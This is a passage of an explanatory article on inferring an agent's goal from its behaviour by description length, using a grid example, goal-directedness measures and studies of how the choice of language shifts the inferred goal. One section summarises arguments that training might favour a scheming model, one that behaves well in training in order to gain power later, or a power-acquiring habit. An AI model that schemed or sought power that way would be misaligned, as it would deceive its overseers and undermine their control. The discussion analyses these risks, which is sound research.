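In the last stage, the estimates gradually fell while the behaviour stayed almost the same, so the same policy can have descriptions of different lengths within one architecture.

The theory also predicts that an idealised Bayesian learner will prefer a simpler policy to one with a higher return if the simpler policy's λ is lower by more than n/log n times the difference in return. With the estimates above and n = 100,000 episodes, the learner would prefer heading for the top left to going straight to the cheese as long as its return was at most 0.023 lower, out of a maximum of 1.

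### Penalties on reward models

All these measurements concern networks other than reward models. Blier and Ollivier and Yang and colleagues measured image classifiers, Urdshals and colleagues measured language models, and Elliott and colleagues measured policies. Elliott and colleagues extend their argument to reward models trained on people's preferences, but they did not measure the coefficient of a reward model. The theory predicts that training will favour the rule "longer answers are better" if it fits the preferences about as well as a complex idea of quality.

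Prequential codes would carry over easily to neural reward models, because a model trained on preferences is a classifier that predicts which of two actions an expert chose. The code length would be the sum of the surprisals of these choices. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward would not change the code length.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) trains a reward model in this way but uses a simpler penalty, a multiple of the squared reward, to discourage rewards of excessive scale and complexity. The penalty applies to the network's outputs, not its weights. Over the example grid, the squared rewards sum to 1 for "corner", 8 for both "right column" and "scattered eight", and 32 for "chessboard". Doubling a reward quadruples the penalty without changing the optimal policy. The penalty therefore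 discourages large rewards, but it does not reflect that a column is simpler than eight scattered cells.

### Measuring goal-directedness with a class of utilities

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the assumption that an agent pursues some goal predicts its behaviour. They define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, in three steps:

1. For a utility function U, find the policies that are as random as possible at each level of expected utility. In a Markov decision process, these are Boltzmann-like policies with different values of the rationality parameter β.
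2. Choose the one that best predicts the agent's actions.
3. Subtract the surprisal of the actions under this policy from their surprisal under random choice.

With base-2 logarithms, the result is the number of bits that the goal saves. For example, a mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per choice, and one that always goes towards it scores 1 bit. Multiplying the utility by a constant, even a negative one, doesn't change the score, since β adjusts. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore also scores 1 bit for a utility that rewards getting it.

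When the goal is unknown, the score is the maximum over a class of utility functions. Enlarging the class can't lower the maximum, and the score includes no penalty for complicated utilities. If the class includes rewards for actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the class then contains a reward for taking exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing a class that excludes actions, and mention penalizing complex utilities as another option.

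The running example shows both effects. Suppose the agent presses up ten times after reaching the corner. Encoding each action takes 2 bits if the agent chooses at random, so the seven earlier moves save 14 bits under either goal. Each press saves 1 bit under "corner" or 0.42 bits under "right column". A class containing only "right column" gives a score of 18.2 bits. Adding "corner" raises the score to 24 bits, and allowing rewards for actions raises it to 34.

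Subtracting the utility's description length would bring back the two-part score. "Corner" would then predict better than random choice only after more than 34 presses with a 48-bit threshold unit, or more than 1,026 presses with the 1,040-bit network. Whether the agent counts as having a goal would therefore depend partly on the size of the network.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. They compared the environment's actual reward with a neural class, whose utilities came from a network with 256 hidden units. That is enough to give each of the 40 squares its own value, so the class is about as flexible as a table. For optimal policies, they varied the length of the goal region:

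| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the neural class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a longer goal region, the neural class scored up to twice as high as the actual reward. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better. The method therefore attributed a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising. Similarly, an observer on the example grid may infer "corner" from an agent whose goal is the right column.

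In the one-square case, the neural class scored lower, although it should be able to express the actual reward. Training a network may not find the best utility function, so the method gives only a lower bound on the class's score.

The class mattered even more for agents that sometimes acted at random. When 10% of choices were random, the actual reward scored 2.4 and the neural class scored 26.1. One likely reason is that the actual reward penalizes falling off the cliff so heavily that a competent agent should hardly ever risk it, while the network can represent values that make such mistakes less surprising.

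The choice of variables can also favour intermediate goals. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, its goal-directedness score for some utility function over those variables is at least as high as for any utility function over the outcome. For example, if an agent is working towards a result next week and can affect it only through tomorrow's situation, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow's situation.

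They also hope to define utilities over a network's internal states. Arghal and colleagues took a step toward this by training probes, small classifiers that read information from a larger network's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map of the grid, including the goal's approximate position, from the language model navigating it. But a powerful enough probe may compute much of this information itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) addresses this by measuring description length with variational and prequential codes, so a complicated probe adds to the length.

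### Which goals are simple for a trained network?

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers relies on simplicity:

1. Power is useful for many purposes, so a wide variety of goals could motivate scheming.
2. A model that performs well without scheming needs a goal from a narrower range, closely tied to what training rewards.
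3. If training favours goals that are simple to represent in the network's parameters, the wider range gives it more chances to find a very simple one.
4. Training may therefore favour a goal that leads to scheming.

Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of any one of them. Suppose 1,000 scheming goals take 30 bits each and one harmless goal takes 25. The harmless goal is 32 times as probable as any particular scheming goal, but the scheming goals together are about 31 times as probable as the harmless one, only because there are so many of them. The simplicity argument needs at least one scheming goal to have a shorter description than the harmless goal.

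The argument also treats the models as differing only in the content of their goals, but a schemer has to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning might require extra parameters. If it does, they could outweigh the saving. The saving may be small in any case, because a trained network already represents many concepts that a goal could refer to. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes at most 20 bits, little more than the size of a single 16-bit weight.

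"Simple in the parameters" is also ambiguous, since many settings of the weights can implement the same function. Even for one threshold unit, "right column" is simpler than "corner" if we count the weights left after pruning, but "corner" is simpler if we measure how often random weights produce each function.

Later work offers the local learning coefficient as a more definite measure. According to *Patterning* (2026), it determines which of several solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner favours. The coefficient covers everything the network does to produce its behaviour, so it would count the schemer's extra reasoning together with its goal and cannot show which goal is simpler.

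Elliott and colleagues use the coefficient to make a version of the argument about power. For a model trained in many environments, one habit of acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment. A learner could then favour that habit even if it earned somewhat less reward. They do not measure such a case, and it is still an open question how closely ordinary training follows their idealised Bayesian learner.

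## How far the attributed goal changes with the language

The table below compares the running example's length in nine of the languages. A dash means the language cannot express the reward, and ≤ marks an upper bound. The last column gives the number of times the agent must press into the wall, once it is in the corner, for "corner" to have a lower two-part score than "right column".

| Language | Corner | Right column | Chessboard | Scattered eight | Presses needed |
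|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table, 1 bit per cell | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| list of rewarded cells | 12.0 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 38.1 | 0 |
| row and column features | – (substitute 11.0) | 8.1 | – | – | 5 |
| conjunctions with negation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 31.5 | ≤ 86.2 | 1 |
| single automaton | 3,167 | 131 | 3,353 | 3,209 | about 5,190 |
| 16-symbol programs | 28 | 12 | 28 | ≤ 252 | 28 |
| the same programs under a grammar | 20.3 | 9.2 | 23.5 | ≤ 176.7 | 20 |
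| threshold unit | 48 | 48 | – | – | 1 |
| network with 16 hidden units | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1 |

"Corner" is 26 bits shorter than "right column" as a list and 16 bits longer as a program. A list's length grows with the number of cells, which is one for "corner" and eight for "right column". A program's length grows with the number of conditions, which is two for "corner" and one for "right column". The two rewards tie in four languages, where length depends on neither number. The table and the two networks have a fixed format, and the conjunction code gives every formula the same length, however many conditions it joins.

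Before the agent reaches the corner, an observer who uses lists and one who uses programs therefore disagree about the odds by 42 bits, a factor of more than four trillion, even though both prefer short descriptions and have seen the same moves. In all nine languages, however, the description of "scattered eight" is at least as long as that of "right column".

### How much behaviour overturns a head start

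Only the presses in the corner help to distinguish "corner" from "right column". Two actions are optimal there under "corner" and three under "right column", so if the agent makes no mistakes, each press up or right takes 1 bit to encode under "corner" and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits under "right column".

Let L_C and L_R be the description lengths of the two rewards. After n presses, the scores are

score("corner") = L_C + n

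score("right column") = L_R + n log₂ 3.

"Corner" has the lower score when

n > (L_C − L_R) / (log₂ 3 − 1) = (L_C − L_R) / 0.585.

For any two rewards, the number of steps needed is the difference in length divided by the difference in surprisal per step. For programs that is 16/0.585 = 27.4, so "corner" overtakes on the 28th press. The same calculation gives the other entries in the last column of the table.

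"Corner" overtakes "right column" but doesn't become the attributed goal, because in the 16-symbol language the reward for the diagonal ranks first from the twelfth press onward.

The observer needs more presses if the agent makes mistakes. If the agent takes a non-optimal action 10% of the time, a press down has a probability of 5% under "corner" and 30% under "right column". When the goal is the corner, an occasional mistaken press down is evidence against that goal, and the average gain falls from 0.58 bits per press to 0.35. An observer who uses programs then needs about 46 presses instead of 28.

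If the goal is the right column, an observer who uses lists starts with 26 bits in favour of the wrong answer, "corner". Without mistakes, one press down corrects this, because that press has zero probability under "corner". With mistakes, "right column" gains an average of 0.52 bits per press, so the correction takes about 50 presses.

Orseau and colleagues write that prior bias quickly vanishes as the record grows, referring to predictions of the observed behaviour. For the attributed goal, how quickly it vanishes depends on the difference in surprisal per step between candidate goals, which can be zero, in which case the bias remains.

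### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Once the agent has arrived in the corner, "corner" and the diagonal are such a pair, because both make exactly up and right optimal there. In the 16-symbol language, the diagonal stays 9 bits ahead however long the agent remains, so an observer using that language gives it odds of 512 to 1. With lists, "corner" starts 26 bits ahead and gains 7 more from the moves along the top row. It then stays 33 bits ahead, so an observer using lists gives it odds of about 9 billion to 1.

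More complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour need not help. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of rewards that fit a known policy, for agents whose objective includes a bonus for random choice. If π_t(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s at step t, the rewards are

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s),

where ν can be any function of the step and the state that is zero at the end. The first term copies the policy, and the other two are a form of potential shaping. The paper uses sparsity and rank as priors for choosing one reward from the set.

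Sparsity and rank can also order goals differently. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. If we write the grid's rewards as an 8 by 8 matrix, "corner" and "right column" both have rank 1, "chessboard" has rank 2 and the diagonal has rank 8. "Corner" and "right column" therefore tie under a preference for low rank, and the diagonal comes last. A preference for few rewarded cells instead favours "corner" over "right column", which ties with the diagonal.

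The ambiguity remains when the goal depends on past events. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) assume that the observer knows the agent's action probabilities in every state after every sequence of events up to a certain length. They prove that their algorithm then recovers the true reward machine, but only up to a class of machines that fit such data equally well.

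Observing an agent in a different situation can distinguish goals that a longer record of the same situation cannot. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observations from environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantee that a reward transfers to new ones, even if the observer has not fully identified it. On the grid, no number of presses in the corner can show whether the agent wants the corner or the diagonal. But an agent placed at (1,1) presses up or right if it wants the corner, and down or left if it wants the diagonal. If it makes no mistakes, one press is enough to tell which it wants.

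Changing the start also shortens the wait in the original comparison. From (8,1), only up is optimal under "corner", while right and down are also optimal under "right column". Seven moves up therefore favor "corner" by 11.1 bits, which reduces its deficit in the program language from 16 bits to 4.9. Nine presses in the corner make up the rest.

### Gaps that grow with the grid

On a grid of fixed size, if two languages can both express every reward, the difference between their description lengths for the same reward is bounded. This difference may grow without limit as the grid grows, and lists and programs are an example of this in both directions. Let the grid have n rows and n columns, with n even, and let N = n² be the number of cells.

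"Chessboard" is much shorter as a program:

1. It has N/2 rewarded cells, so the list takes log₂(N + 1) + log₂ C(N, N/2) bits.
2. The N + 1 numbers C(N, 0), C(N, 1), …, C(N, N) add up to 2^N. The middle one is the largest, so it is at least 2^N/(N + 1).
3. The list therefore takes at least N bits.
4. The program `= mod x 2 mod y 2` takes 28 bits on every grid.

The difference is at least n² − 28 bits on an n by n grid, so no constant bounds it for every n. This minimum is 36 bits on the 8 by 8 grid and 9,972 bits on a 100 by 100 grid.

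Scattered cells are shorter as lists. The proof counts how many rewards the 16-symbol language can express with a given number of symbols:

1. There are 16^m strings of m symbols, but most of them are not valid expressions. A count of the valid ones shows that fewer than 9^m expressions have m symbols or fewer.
2. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n cells. If every choice is to have its own expression, at least one needs more than log₂ C(N, n) / log₂ 9 symbols.
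3. Each symbol takes 4 bits and log₂ 9 is 3.17, so this choice takes more than 1.26 log₂ C(N, n) bits.
4. As a list, it takes log₂ C(N, n) + log₂(N + 1) bits.

The program is longer by at least 0.26 log₂ C(N, n) − log₂(N + 1) bits. Since C(N, n) is at least n^n, the first term grows at least as fast as 0.26 n log₂ n, while the second grows like 2 log₂ n. On the 100 by 100 grid, the program is at least 197 bits longer for some choice of 100 cells.

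One reward's head start over another also grows. On that larger grid, "corner" takes 26.6 bits as a list and "right column" takes 816.6. Each press gives the same evidence as before, because the number of optimal actions in the corner hasn't changed. If the goal is the column and the agent makes mistakes 10% of the time, an observer who uses lists now needs about 1,500 presses to find out, compared with 50 on the small grid.

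Kosoy's statement that a change of machine alters a score only by O(1) therefore doesn't apply to languages like these. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) similarly relies on the invariance theorem. It measures how hard an environment is by the complexity of the policies that do well in it. The paper describes policies in one simple language, compresses them, and cites the theorem as making the measure more independent of the language. The theorem applies only between universal languages, and for short policies the constant can exceed the length of the whole description. The paper also argues that counting many equivalent expressions of a policy makes the estimate more robust, and this argument doesn't depend on the theorem.

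### Most rewards are long in every language

In any language with a prefix code, at most 2^54 rewards can have descriptions of 54 bits or fewer. The grid has 2^64 rewards with values 0 and 1, so at least 1,023 out of every 1,024 of them take more than 54 bits.

Using several languages hardly changes this. Each of the nine languages in the table can describe at most one reward in 1,024 in 54 bits or fewer, so even if no two of them gave short descriptions to the same rewards, fewer than 1% of all rewards would have a short description in any of them. An observer can therefore be confident, without choosing a language, that a reward picked at random has no short description.

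The counting argument is of little use for goal attribution, because people don't pick the candidates they take seriously at random. "Corner", "right column" and the diagonal all belong to the small minority of rewards with a short description in at least one language. The argument limits the size of that minority but doesn't identify the rewards in it.

### Comparisons outside reward learning

The arguments so far show how much a change of language could matter, but measuring its effect in practice requires experiments. Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that infers rewards from the same behaviour while varying the language. In the nearest case, which is older, Lauffer and colleagues inferred a different task from the same demonstrations when they replaced one automaton with several. Researchers in two other fields have compared languages more systematically.

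*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2007) estimates the complexity of short bit strings by running whole families of small machines and counting their outputs, instead of choosing one universal machine. A string that many machines produce gets a high probability, and so a low complexity. One family was all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols. Another was the 256 simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours.

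*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* compares the two rankings using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.94 for strings of length 4, fell to 0.44 at length 6, and was about 0.8 at lengths 9 to 12. Before ranking, the paper merged strings that are mirror images of each other or differ only by swapping 0 and 1. At length 12 this leaves 1,056 groups, but the comparison covered only 11 of them, so the good agreement at that length is evidence about only a few strings.

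A later comparison found much less agreement. Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, sampled 2,000 slightly larger Turing machines and 2,000 slightly larger cellular automata, and ranked every string separately. The correlation coefficient between the two rankings was 0.37 at length 4, 0 at length 6 and 0.03 at length 7. They also tried tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. The tag systems' rankings had almost no relation to the Turing machines' rankings at those three lengths. All three kinds of machine can perform universal computation, so the invariance theorem permits this sort of disagreement for short objects.

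Rankings agree better within one kind of machine. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) reports that going from three to four states in a Turing machine moved only 17 of 128 strings, by at most 20 places. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* reports a coefficient of 0.93 for going from four to five states, but 20 strings that the smaller machines had ranked as equal moved by 600 places or more.

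Weaker languages have a different problem, because they cannot describe some goals at all. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) compared Turing machines with context-free grammars and with finite transducers, which are finite automata that produce output. The weaker models preserved some of the ranking of strings but never generated the most complex ones. Of the strings with up to 12 bits, transducers produced 294 in one count and 1,038 in another, while five-state Turing machines produced 8,190. Similarly, the row and column features on the grid give "right column" a short description but have none for "chessboard".

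The other group, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), studied people. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, they asked which logical primitives best explain how people learn rules. They assumed that people find rules with shorter descriptions easier to learn, so people's errors are evidence about the language they think in. For example, "red or square, but not both" has a longer description than "red or square" if the primitives are "and", "or" and "not". If "exclusive or" is also a primitive, the two descriptions have the same length and the rules should be equally easy to learn.

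They recruited 1,596 participants online and taught them 108 concepts. Each participant had to work out which objects in a set an invented word applied to, and saw the right answers before moving on to the next set. For each candidate language, the researchers built a model that learns by Bayesian inference with a preference for short rules. They fitted its parameters, including the probability of each primitive, to the responses on one sequence of sets and tested it on another. The results for some of the languages, on concepts that need only simple logic, were as follows:

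| Language | Log-likelihood on new responses | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, if and only if | −16,297 | 88% |
| "or" of "and"s | −16,344 | 89% |
| and, or, not | −16,427 | 87% |
| Horn clauses ("if a and b, then c") | −16,482 | 87% |
| "not both" only | −16,816 | 84% |
| first language, no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% |

Removing the preference for short rules lowered the log-likelihood by 2,825. Replacing the best set of logical primitives with the worst one tested, "neither … nor" on its own, lowered it by 563. The preference for short rules therefore mattered about five times as much as the choice among these languages. The data could not distinguish between the best four languages, but they were evidence against those with minimal sets of primitives, even though "not both" alone can express everything the larger sets can.

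That is more encouraging than the results on short strings, with some reservations. The study fitted the probabilities of each language's primitives to the participants, which reduces the differences between languages. All the languages also had the same features for shape, colour and size, so the study did not test the kind of change that separates lists from programs on the grid. Finally, it measured what is simple for people learning a rule. A language that fits those people may be a good choice for predicting which goal a human observer will attribute, but the fit is not evidence about how the agent represents its goal.

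### Possible remedies

The least demanding remedy is to report the result in several languages. Lauffer and colleagues do something similar for sets of automata, where no single order of size is obviously right. They keep every solution that no other solution beats, meaning that none is at least as small in every component and smaller in one. The same idea works for scores in different languages. After 50 presses in the corner, the scores on the grid are:

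| Reward | Score with lists | Score with programs |
|---|---|---|
| corner | 62.0 | 78.0 |
| diagonal | 95.1 | 69.0 |
| right column | 117.3 | 91.2 |

"Right column" is eliminated because the other two goals rank above it in both languages. "Corner" and the diagonal remain, and no number of further presses will eliminate either. An observer who reports both can add that they make the same prediction for an agent in the corner but different predictions for an agent at (1,1), so observing an agent there could distinguish them.

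Another approach removes the designer's choice of primitives by deriving the goals from the environment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) warns that a hand-written set of goals can distort results, for instance by listing some goals in many more variations than others. It suggests making each possible state a goal. On the grid, this gives the menu of 64 single cells, which cannot express "right column". The designer must still choose how to define a state. Splitting the corner cell in two, as the lamp did, would give that corner two goals instead of one.

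Counting the length of the primitives themselves goes further, because the definitions that make a language convenient then add to the total. Finite-state complexity, which Zenil and colleagues used for transducers, works this way. It describes a string by a transducer and an input that makes the transducer print the string, and counts the length of both. Because the transducer is part of the description, the shortest length is computable and a version of the invariance theorem holds, although the usual proof fails because no transducer can imitate all the others. The shortest length is never more than the string's own length plus 8 bits, since 8 bits are enough to describe the transducer that copies its input.

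On the grid, the primitive `both` shortened "corner" from 28 bits to 8.2. Its definition, `and = x a = y a` for any number a, has seven symbols and takes about 29 bits, which brings the total for "corner" to about 37 bits. Counting the definition doesn't remove the dependence on language, because the definition's length also depends on the language it is written in. A designer who starts with `both` and defines `and` from other primitives would get different totals.

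Piantadosi and colleagues' method penalizes primitives indirectly, because a language with too many of them can fit the first set of responses too closely and then predict new ones badly. The equivalent for goal attribution would be to fit a language to some agents with known goals and test it on others. The result would depend on which agents were used.

The last remedy is to combine languages. With m languages, each description can begin with log₂ m bits that identify its language. Every reward then takes at most log₂ m bits more than in the language that describes it most briefly. With lists and programs, this adds 1 bit, so "corner", as a list, and "right column", as a program, both take 13.0 bits. The first press in the corner puts "corner" ahead of "right column". "Corner" is also 7 bits ahead of the diagonal, which takes 13 bits but explains the moves along the top row less well. The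 combined language therefore avoids the program language's mistake.

Combining languages also keeps the gaps from growing with the grid for observers who agree on the set of languages, even if they disagree about how probable each language is. If none of them gives any language a probability below 1/10, the labels that name the languages take at most 3.3 bits. The length of any reward then differs by at most 3.3 bits between any two of these observers, on a grid of any size.

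Observers still have to agree on which languages to combine. If an observer combines programs with row and column features instead of lists, "right column" takes 9.1 bits and the substitute for "corner" takes 12.0, so "right column" leads until the fifth press. If a third language with the codeword 0 for "scattered eight" is added to lists and programs, that reward takes 2.6 bits and becomes the shortest of the four. Excluding such a language again requires a rule for which languages are reasonable.
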